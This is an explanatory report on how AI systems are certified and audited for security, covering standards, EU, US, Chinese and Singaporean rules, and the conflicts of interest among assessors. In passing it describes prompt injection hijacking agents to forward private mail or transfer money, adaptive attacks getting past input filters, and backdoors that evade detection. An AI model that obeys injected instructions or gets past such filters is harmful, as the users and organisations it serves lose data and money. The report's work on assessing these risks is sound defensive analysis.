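| NIST IR 8605 | Method for the overlays | Outline |
| NIST IR 8605A | Overlay for predictive AI | Outline |
| NIST IR 8605B | Overlay for generative AI | Planned |
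| NIST IR 8605C | Overlay for AI developers | Planned |
| NIST IR 8605D | Overlay for agents | Planned |
| NIST IR 8596 | Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft |

NIST intends to finish all the overlays in 2027 if it has the resources. It plans to release the one for agents last, which is unfortunate because a successful prompt injection can make an agent delete a file or transfer money. But starting with predictive AI lets NIST try out the format on systems that researchers have studied for longer.

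### A certificate for how a company manages AI

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines. The auditor asks who may approve a new model, how the company assesses risks and what happens when something goes wrong. The auditor then looks for records showing that people follow the rules.

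Suprema, a South Korean company that makes fingerprint and face readers for doors, obtained such a certificate in July 2026. In *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that an independent, accredited body examined the company's policies, lines of accountability, risk controls and oversight. The certificate covers the AI in two of Suprema's product series and in its software platform. The company already had certificates for managing information security and privacy.

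A hospital that wants to put one of these readers on its pharmacy door still can't learn from the certificate:

- how often the reader lets in the wrong person
- whether a printed photograph or a mask would open the door
- whether patterned glasses could make it mistake a stranger for a pharmacist
- whether anyone tampered with the data that trained it

Suprema may have tested all of this, and nothing in Lagonsin's account suggests that Suprema's products are weak, but the certificate doesn't show whether it did. Lagonsin states that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. A company could therefore hold the certificate whether its reader opened for one mask in five or one in 5,000. But the certificate's scope names the products, so a hurried buyer could easily conclude that the auditors tested them against attacks.

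The audit still has some value to a buyer. If a researcher finds a mask that fools the product, a company with a working management system should have someone responsible for the problem and a procedure for fixing it. The certificate also gives buyers some protection against suppliers that only claim to have such procedures, which was the reason Suprema's chief executive gave for seeking it.

### A private scheme

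HITRUST, an American company best known for certifying organisations that handle health records, has offered an AI security certification since late 2024. The certification adds as many as 44 AI-specific requirements to one of HITRUST's ordinary security assessments. An outside firm checks the customer's controls, and HITRUST reviews the firm's work and decides whether to issue the certificate.

This assessment covers a particular AI system and the computers around it, and its requirements are about security, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general. A hospital would therefore learn more from it about who can reach the model and whether the supplier monitors it. However, the assessor scores how fully the supplier has put each control into practice, so a supplier could earn a good score for a properly maintained input filter that most adaptive attacks get past. Nasr and colleagues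 found filters like that when they tested published defences.

### An attempt to score the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure the security gaps in such documents. Five researchers read three of them line by line: NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security or expose data. Four industry experts then checked the findings. The work ran from May 2023 to May 2024.

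The team found 136 concerns. It sorted them by cause, such as a missing instruction, an ambiguous description or a control that nobody could enforce. It rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and combined the two in a risk score. To see how much a cause contributed, it calculated

contribution of a cause = total risk score of the concerns with that cause / total risk score of all concerns.

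Under-defined processes in ALTAI had an average score of 0.33 on this measure, or about a third of the risk. The study also reports that NIST's framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the British toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

Those percentages are shares of the problems that the researchers found in each document, not of all the ways to attack an AI system. A detailed document gives readers more to object to than one that ignores a subject, which may give them nothing. The probabilities and severities are the researchers' opinions. They agreed closely about where the concerns were, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could still be wrong, and their judgements are far too imprecise to justify two decimal places.

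A bigger problem is that none of the three documents is a security standard. The study acknowledges this but says many organisations use them as if they were. If so, the finding is a useful warning to those organisations, but it shows little about how well security standards work. The study also didn't check whether organisations that followed the documents suffered more or fewer successful attacks. It finished before ETSI published its standard and NIST began its overlays.

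*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* is more useful for its list of causes than for its scores. "Withstand adversarial AI attacks" is a good example of an ambiguous description, and "tested as part of a security assessment process" lacks the details an assessor needs. Security standards outside AI have similar faults. The paper borrowed its method from an earlier audit of three digital security standards, which found 148 issues, including requirements that weren't specific enough.

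### Should a standard prescribe the process or the result?

These documents consist almost entirely of process requirements, which specify what an organisation must do. A performance requirement would instead specify a result, such as that no more than 2% of a stated set of attacks succeed.

Process requirements stay relevant when the attacks change. A rule that a company must regularly review new threats made sense before prompt injection was a concern, and it still does. A limit on how often the image attacks of 2018 may succeed would not help someone buying an e-mail assistant. Committees also work slowly. ETSI took eight months to turn its existing specification into a European standard, and a list of attacks could be out of date by the end of such a process.

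For some dangers, an assessor can also check little besides the developer's process. Nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in an arbitrary model, so a performance test for poisoned data would be unreliable. ETSI requires developers to document where their public training data came from, and recommends recording the web address and the date of collection. If researchers later discover that somebody replaced the content at an address, a developer can use these records to check whether it downloaded the page before or after the change, though the records don't prevent the attack.

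A company can meet every process requirement and still sell a product that the first competent attacker can break. The requirements may even make products less secure if the security team spends its time on documents instead of testing attacks. These problems are less serious if companies that follow the process generally end up with more resistant products, which seems plausible because a company that looks for weaknesses will find some of them. Neither the standards nor the gap study measures whether this happens, but somebody could do so by running the same attacks against products from certified and uncertified companies.

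Performance requirements give buyers information that a process audit misses, since the developers of the strongest and weakest models in the 2026 competition could have had equally good paperwork. They also let suppliers choose the cheapest defence that works. Their weakness is measurement, because researchers have not agreed on a method or a pass mark. A bad performance test may mislead buyers more than an honest process audit, because buyers can mistake a score for proof.

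A standard can also prescribe a feature of the design. The same concern about a hospital's e-mail assistant could lead to any of these rules:

| Kind of rule | Possible wording | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The supplier tests every release against prompt injection and keeps the results | Test reports | Any result will do |
| Performance | At most 2% of 600 adaptive attacks make the assistant forward private mail | A laboratory's count | A more skilled tester may get a different count |
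| Design | The assistant cannot send mail to a new address until the user approves it | Settings, code and a few direct tests | The user may approve without reading |

The design rule is the easiest to assess if ordinary software outside the model enforces it. Two assessors can each try to send mail to a new address and see whether the software blocks it. The rule holds even if the model obeys every hidden instruction. ETSI's provision on permissions has the same purpose but is worded more generally.

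Design rules work only for actions that software can recognise and block. An attacker might instead make the assistant omit a patient's allergy warning from a summary. The assistant needs no special permission for that, and the supplier's records won't show it, so an assessor would have to attack the assistant and read the summaries.

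## Which laws and buyers demand an independent assessment?

Companies pay for an independent assessment mainly when a regulator may otherwise keep their product off the market or a customer may refuse to buy it. In late 2026, few companies face either consequence over the security of an AI system. The European Union will require outside assessment of some biometric systems and of AI in some regulated products, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, but neither requirement has taken effect. Neither will require the supplier of a hospital's e-mail assistant to hire a laboratory to test it with attacks.

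### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. The article lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, which together cover much of NIST's taxonomy. It doesn't name prompt injection, although a stranger's hidden instructions are plainly an attempt to alter a system's output. It also sets no pass mark. The appropriate level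 depends on the circumstances and the risks, so two assessors could disagree about it as easily as about ETSI's "withstand".

#### How a supplier gets the benefit of the doubt

A supplier may argue its own case that a system meets Article 15 of the AI Act, but the act allows easier routes. One is to follow a harmonised standard, which gives the system a presumption of conformity once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. The authorities can still challenge the system, but they have to show what is wrong with it. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 does not bring this presumption, because ETSI did not write it as a harmonised standard for the act.

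Article 42 creates a similar presumption for a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme, but only for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 and only as far as the certificate covers those requirements. The first EU scheme, EUCC, grew out of methods for evaluating products such as smart cards. A certificate that a chip protects its secret keys wouldn't show that a vision model running on the chip can read a road sign with a sticker on it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on products with digital parts, a high-risk AI system that falls within the act's scope and meets the act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

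A presumption only settles who has to prove what. If a standard prescribes a weak test, the authorities will have to start by assuming that products that pass it are secure enough.

#### Who may assess themselves

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment, but it does not yet include the EU's July 2026 changes to the article.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Example in a hospital |
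|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometrics | A notified body, unless the supplier has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself | A camera that infers patients' emotions |
| Other fields in Annex III | The supplier | Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | Software that looks for tumours in X-rays |
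| AI that is not high-risk | Nobody | An e-mail assistant |

As long as the harmonised standards are missing, every supplier of a biometric system has to go to a notified body. Once the standards exist, suppliers that follow them can assess themselves instead, so progress on standards may reduce the number of independent assessments. In the other Annex III fields, suppliers assess themselves with or without standards. The Commission can extend the notified bodies' role to those fields, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

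A notified body reviews the supplier's quality management and technical documents. If the body isn't satisfied with the supplier's tests, it has to run its own, which could include attacks. Its certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years, which is a long time for a security claim because one new attack can make the test results out of date.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. This exemption makes it possible to sell such systems, but a supplier can't document in advance the changes an attacker will cause by manipulating what the system learns.

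The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of models with "systemic risk" have had to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against theft and hacking. The act lets them do the testing themselves, but developers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

#### Why the duties start later

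The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards, but they missed the original 2025 target. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, attributes the postponement to delays in both the standards and the national arrangements for assessing conformity, which together had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

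The amendment entered into force on 27 July. National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association.

The Omnibus is also meant to increase the supply of assessors. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an assessment body can now apply once to work under both the AI Act and the law for a particular kind of product. The same amendment removes machinery from the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules.

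There is a good case for the delay. Without a standard, each notified body would have had to decide what level of robustness was appropriate, and suppliers could have shopped around for the most lenient body. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. More time also doesn't guarantee a better test, because the committees, like everyone else, haven't solved the problem of measuring robustness.

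### A self-certified art installation

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify the emotion recognition in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's facial expressions, as recorded by a webcam. They used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They examined only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for the rest, including safety and security.

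The original software was no longer under development, so the team first rebuilt its model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. The model was right 54% of the time, which had looked acceptable. But when the team tested it, its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely.

They then built a larger model, with over 300,000 parameters instead of about 1,700, and trained it on more photographs, labelled by gender, race and age group. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The team concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. But if both figures describe the same photographs, the model is now overconfident, because it is right less often than its confidence implies.

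The new model was also right for only 46% of people aged 70 or over. The team accepted this because they couldn't find more training photographs of old people, who are not the installation's main audience. They say the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. A model with this test result could therefore be certified for an art gallery but not for a geriatric ward.

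The team tested the model on blurred, noisy and badly lit images and on faces with simulated head coverings. These are useful checks of reliability, but none involved an attacker. Patterned glasses made to deceive the model might have produced quite different results.

Autischer and colleagues say that their assessment does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The Act's harmonised standards don't exist yet, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so without those standards, Article 43 requires a supplier to use a notified body instead of assessing itself.

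The study covers one small model, and the people who built it also judged it. But in it, a simple test revealed a serious fault that documents had hidden. This is relevant to notified bodies because much of their work is reading documents.

### Assessors without a legal mandate

Assessment companies are already selling help with the postponed duties. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies companies, launched three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers.

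The biometrics scheme follows the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies. BSI reviews the technical documents, the supplier's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and its data. The procedure is meant to lead to an EU certificate, but BSI can't issue a valid one because no EU state has yet designated it as a notified body. For now the scheme is a pilot that helps suppliers prepare. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, since the act doesn't class them as high-risk biometrics. A fingerprint reader on a pharmacy door would normally be excluded for this reason.

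Accreditation is not enough either. In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council recognised DEKRA, one of BSI's competitors, as competent to assess the same kinds of biometric system. By October DEKRA had not announced a designation, so it too lacked the legal power to issue the certificate.

BSI's second scheme tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. The results therefore reflect the supplier's own data, instructions and filters as well as the model. Biometric Update lists measures such as correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity, but not resistance to attack. An e-mail assistant could do well on all of them and still be tricked into forwarding private mail to a stranger.

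The third scheme is for products for which an outside assessment isn't compulsory. BSI uses NIST's risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 to check how the supplier manages a particular product's risks. Successful suppliers receive a certificate and may use BSI's Mark of Trust. Because the certificate covers one product, it should be more informative than one for the whole company's AI management, but it still describes how the supplier handles risk.

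Commercial pressure may matter more than the law for such products. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. However, BSI sells such validation, and people may say they would trust a validated product more without being willing to pay extra for it. Buyers who want outside evidence also need to specify which kind. If a hospital's contract requires only "independent AI certification", any of BSI's certificates might satisfy it, but none would show how often prompt injections succeed.

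### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The clearest American demand for AI security comes from a buyer, the Pentagon. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering poisoned data, adversarial tampering, theft of AI systems and insider risks. The Pentagon is then supposed to turn the framework into contract requirements. It had until mid-June 2026 to give Congress a progress report and a timetable.

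The section sets no pass mark or test method, so its effect depends on how the contracts are worded. A strict clause could change suppliers' behaviour quickly, since a company that depends on defence work can't easily ignore it. A clause that requires only a documented process would have the same weakness as the published standards.

Congress pointed to existing schemes as a basis, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive information. At the lowest level, contractors assess themselves. At the second level, many need a certificate from an authorised outside assessor, and the Pentagon's schedule made this a condition of many new contracts from 10 November 2026. The second level's 110 requirements cover matters such as passwords, access rights and network monitoring. They make it harder to steal a model's files, but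 they don't test whether a drone's vision model recognises a painted vehicle.

Civilian agencies have a comparable scheme for cloud services, FedRAMP, in which an independent assessor normally checks the supplier's security controls. For AI itself, the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to have someone who did not work on the system review the impact assessment. The reviewer can work for the same agency. When an agency buys a cloud-hosted chatbot, the outside assessor therefore checks the hosting but leaves the chatbot to the agency.

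### State laws on safety audits

American states are introducing a different kind of audit, which covers security but mainly concerns catastrophic risks from very powerful models.

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York already had similar laws, but without the audit requirement. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

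Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and how well the developer's internal controls work. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides most of what it promises about them. A company that makes modest promises may therefore pass more easily than one that makes ambitious ones.

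The framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. An auditor could find, for example, that half the staff can copy the weights even though the framework limits that access to ten people. The framework doesn't have to cover resistance to prompt injection or poisoned data. An attacker who used a hijacked assistant to steal one hospital's records would cause serious harm, but far less than the law's threshold.

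The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, cited here in a version that predates the signed law, has fairly strong independence rules. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may remove sensitive passages from the report before publishing it.

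A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. Publication of the audit findings may be the stronger incentive, because customers and insurers will see if an auditor found the company breaking its own rules.

#### California

California has so far set rules for AI auditors but has not required any new audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that developers do not have to hire one or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence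 Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company might therefore pay for an audit to improve its chances in court. Whether the audit would help depends on what the auditor examined. An audit of management procedures, for example, would be weak evidence in a lawsuit over a prompt injection.

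The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. SB 813 defines these audits as checks of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, and anyone can report misconduct to the agency.

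Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expects the two laws to be a first step towards audits that are "required or expected". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. Setting rules for auditors first is sensible, because a compulsory audit is useless if the auditor is incompetent. Illinois is instead requiring audits first, with the earliest due just as California's criteria are supposed to be ready and a year before the register.

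#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies would police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

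The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so the accord covers most of the leading American developers. It covers them more than a year before the Illinois audits start. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The accord gives buyers a reason to ask for the auditor's report, but it is not itself evidence that a product resists attack.

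### Singapore and China

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary schemes. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can run on their own systems. AI Verify combines technical tests with questions about the company's procedures, and its 11 principles include security and robustness. It sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a system is free of risk. Singapore's cybersecurity agency also has the Cyber Trust mark, a certificate that independent certification bodies award to organisations. In April 2025 the agency extended the mark to cover AI security. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the mark covers the organisation and not a particular model's resistance to attack.

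China has required security assessments for many generative AI services since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out an assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, but the regulator reviews the result, and a service that fails the review can't lawfully open to the public.

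China has also set numerical thresholds, which Western standards bodies have avoided. Under a technical document from 2024, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a list it should answer. The 5% limit catches models that refuse everything, and a security test could include a similar limit. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

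The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and these numbers mostly measure what the model says, not how secure it is. The first category of forbidden content is material that violates "core socialist values". The questions come from a prepared bank, so the test doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts. A 10% failure rate would also be far too high in a test of resistance to hijacking, because an attacker can try many times.

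China's scheme therefore has legal force but mainly tests content. Singapore's schemes deal more directly with security, but they are voluntary for most companies. A hospital choosing an e-mail assistant would get little help from China's 90% figure. It could borrow a useful contract term from Singapore by asking for the supplier's full AI Verify results, but it would still need to add its own test for prompt injection.

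### Who demands what

| Who demands it | What they demand | From whom | Who checks | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Robustness and cybersecurity, among other duties | Suppliers of high-risk biometric AI | A notified body, or the supplier if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | The same | Suppliers in the other Annex III fields | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |
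| EU, AI Act | The same, where the product's own law doesn't already cover it | Makers of regulated products with high-risk AI | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Pentagon, section 1513 | Security measures for AI | AI contractors | Depends on the contract requirements | Once the requirements are in contracts |
| Pentagon, CMMC level 2 | Protection of sensitive information | Many defence contractors | An authorised outside assessor | 10 November 2026, in stages |
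| US agencies, FedRAMP | Security controls for cloud services | Cloud suppliers | An independent assessor | Already in force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework for catastrophic risks, and compliance with it | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor | 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Expertise and independence | Auditors who want a state designation | A state agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
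| California, AB 1405 | Registration and independence | Auditors who check compliance with state law | A state agency | 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an external auditor | Six companies that signed | The external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| Singapore, AI Verify | Tests and answers about procedures | Companies that volunteer | The company | Since 2022 |
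| Singapore, Cyber Trust mark | Good security practices, including for AI | Organisations that apply | An independent certification body | AI included since April 2025 |
| China, generative AI rules | A security assessment, mainly of content | Public services that could influence opinion | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | August 2023 |

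## Who can be trusted to assess an AI system?

The supplier of an e-mail assistant normally chooses the laboratory that tests it, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the laboratory again the next year. A hospital that uses the assistant relies on the result but pays the laboratory nothing. If the laboratory charges $100,000 a year and hopes to keep the client for five years, it risks losing up to $500,000 by failing the product, while passing it costs the laboratory nothing unless someone later finds out that the test was too easy.

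Even without bribes, a supplier that chooses its own laboratory can ask other companies which ones are strict and avoid them, so every laboratory gains from a reputation for leniency. Leniency is easy to hide in AI security because a laboratory can run a weak test and report the result truthfully. In CAISI's agent-hijacking test, for example, a laboratory that stopped after the older attacks could have reported an attack success rate of 11% instead of 81%.

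There is little evidence yet on how AI assessors behave, but older schemes have faced the same conflict of interest for decades.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

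Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
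4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched those re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of the factories as within this limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. In the re-checks, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

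The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because part of it is due to a few very dirty factories under the old rules.

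The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A high fixed fee, for example, does little good if the factory can still pick a friendly auditor.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factories nor the officials can choose them. The 80% figure comes from the trial, not the statewide scheme.

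### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

An honest certifier can also mislead buyers if its requirements are easy to meet. A dubious online shop has much more to gain from a trust seal on its website than a well-known bank that customers already trust. If both can get the seal easily, the shop is more likely to apply. Economists call this adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, sets out when a seal should raise a buyer's confidence:

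P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. Edelman tested this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a separate e-mail address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on an isolated computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

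Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared more than 500,000 popular sites. Of those with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Because very few sites had a seal, this means an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have it. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy, but a buyer would still have done slightly better to treat the seal as a warning.

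TRUSTe collected its fees from the sites it certified and reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

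TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that certification was more than a formality, but they don't explain why certified sites did worse. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor measured things the seal had never covered. A site could send its users hundreds of e-mails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. Edelman accepts this, but points out that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A hospital could easily make the same mistake with a certificate for AI management.

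A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to identify better sites, though its value was limited. Private certification can therefore work if it is hard enough to obtain. Weak seals can also stay in use for years, because buyers learn slowly and the first holders may be reputable companies. No comparable study exists for AI certificates, but a supplier with a weak product has the most to gain from a certificate that an assessor grants after reviewing only documents.

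### How a product can choose its own examination

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has stronger supervision than TRUSTe had. The supplier normally pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Governments have used the standard since the late 1990s for operating systems, firewalls and smart cards, and the EU's EUCC scheme is based on it.

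The supplier still has considerable control over what the laboratory evaluates. The supplier writes the security target, a document that lists the parts of the product under evaluation, the threats they should resist and the assumptions made about their surroundings. A supplier can leave out a risky feature or assume that nobody dangerous will have access.

Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, at level 4 of the standard's seven levels. The requirements it met assumed a well-managed network without hostile users, and were explicitly unsuitable where determined, well-funded attackers were a concern. The certificate, though accurate, therefore meant little for a computer connected to the internet. The level was also easy to misread, because it describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how strong its defences are.

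Evaluations at the middle levels have commonly cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often taken a year or more. By the time the certificate arrives, the supplier may be selling a newer version, and a customer who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version. When the UK government considered certification for AI assessors, it noted that the time and cost of certifying cybersecurity products had kept many firms out, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW.

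The United States later moved to shared profiles, in which experts set the requirements and tests for a whole class of product. This gives a supplier less freedom to choose an easy target. Without such profiles, AI suppliers would have plenty of that freedom. For example, the supplier of an e-mail assistant could have it evaluated with its ability to send mail switched off, although almost every customer switches it on.

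### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Gujarat's old rules on auditors' qualifications, rotation and punishment failed while the factories chose and paid the auditors. The lesson should apply to AI audits too, because it concerns the auditors' income and has little to do with pollution. Even under Illinois's ban on pay that depends on the result, an auditor chosen by the developer can hope for next year's contract.

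Random assignment is harder to copy because most AI certification is voluntary. A supplier assigned a strict laboratory could withdraw and sell its product without a certificate. Gujarat could force factories to take part by closing those that submitted no audit or cutting off their water and electricity. It had disconnected about one in ten of the factories in the study during the previous year. Even so, around 30% submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt.

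Random assignment also works best if the assessors are interchangeable. The experiment's first year involved 42 audit firms, all certified to take the same readings. A random draw among AI testing laboratories might send chatbot specialists to examine a drone's vision system. An authority could limit the draw to laboratories with the right experience, but that might leave only two or three for an unusual product.

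Re-checks are useful, but they are harder to interpret for AI systems than for chimney emissions. Two technicians who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, so an auditor whose readings are always lower than the re-check is probably cheating. If a second AI laboratory breaks a product that the first one passed, its testers may simply be better, or they may have read a paper published after the first test. Paying laboratories a bonus when their results agree could even do harm, because both would have a reason to use the same familiar attacks.

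Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative that would suit AI better, in which whoever pays the inspector changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI authority could plant a weakness in a product and send it to a laboratory for testing. If the laboratory missed the weakness, the authority would have evidence of a poor test, whether the cause was leniency or lack of skill. The method covers only weaknesses that the authority knows how to plant, and it works only if the laboratory cannot recognise the test product.

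### Too few people with both skills

An AI security assessor needs to be good at both attacking models and auditing companies, and these skills seldom go together. Attacking a model takes inventiveness and up-to-date knowledge of research. Auditing a company takes careful sampling, good records and the ability to defend an unwelcome finding. A gifted attacker may find a new prompt injection but forget to record how many attempts it took, while an experienced auditor may thoroughly document a weak test.

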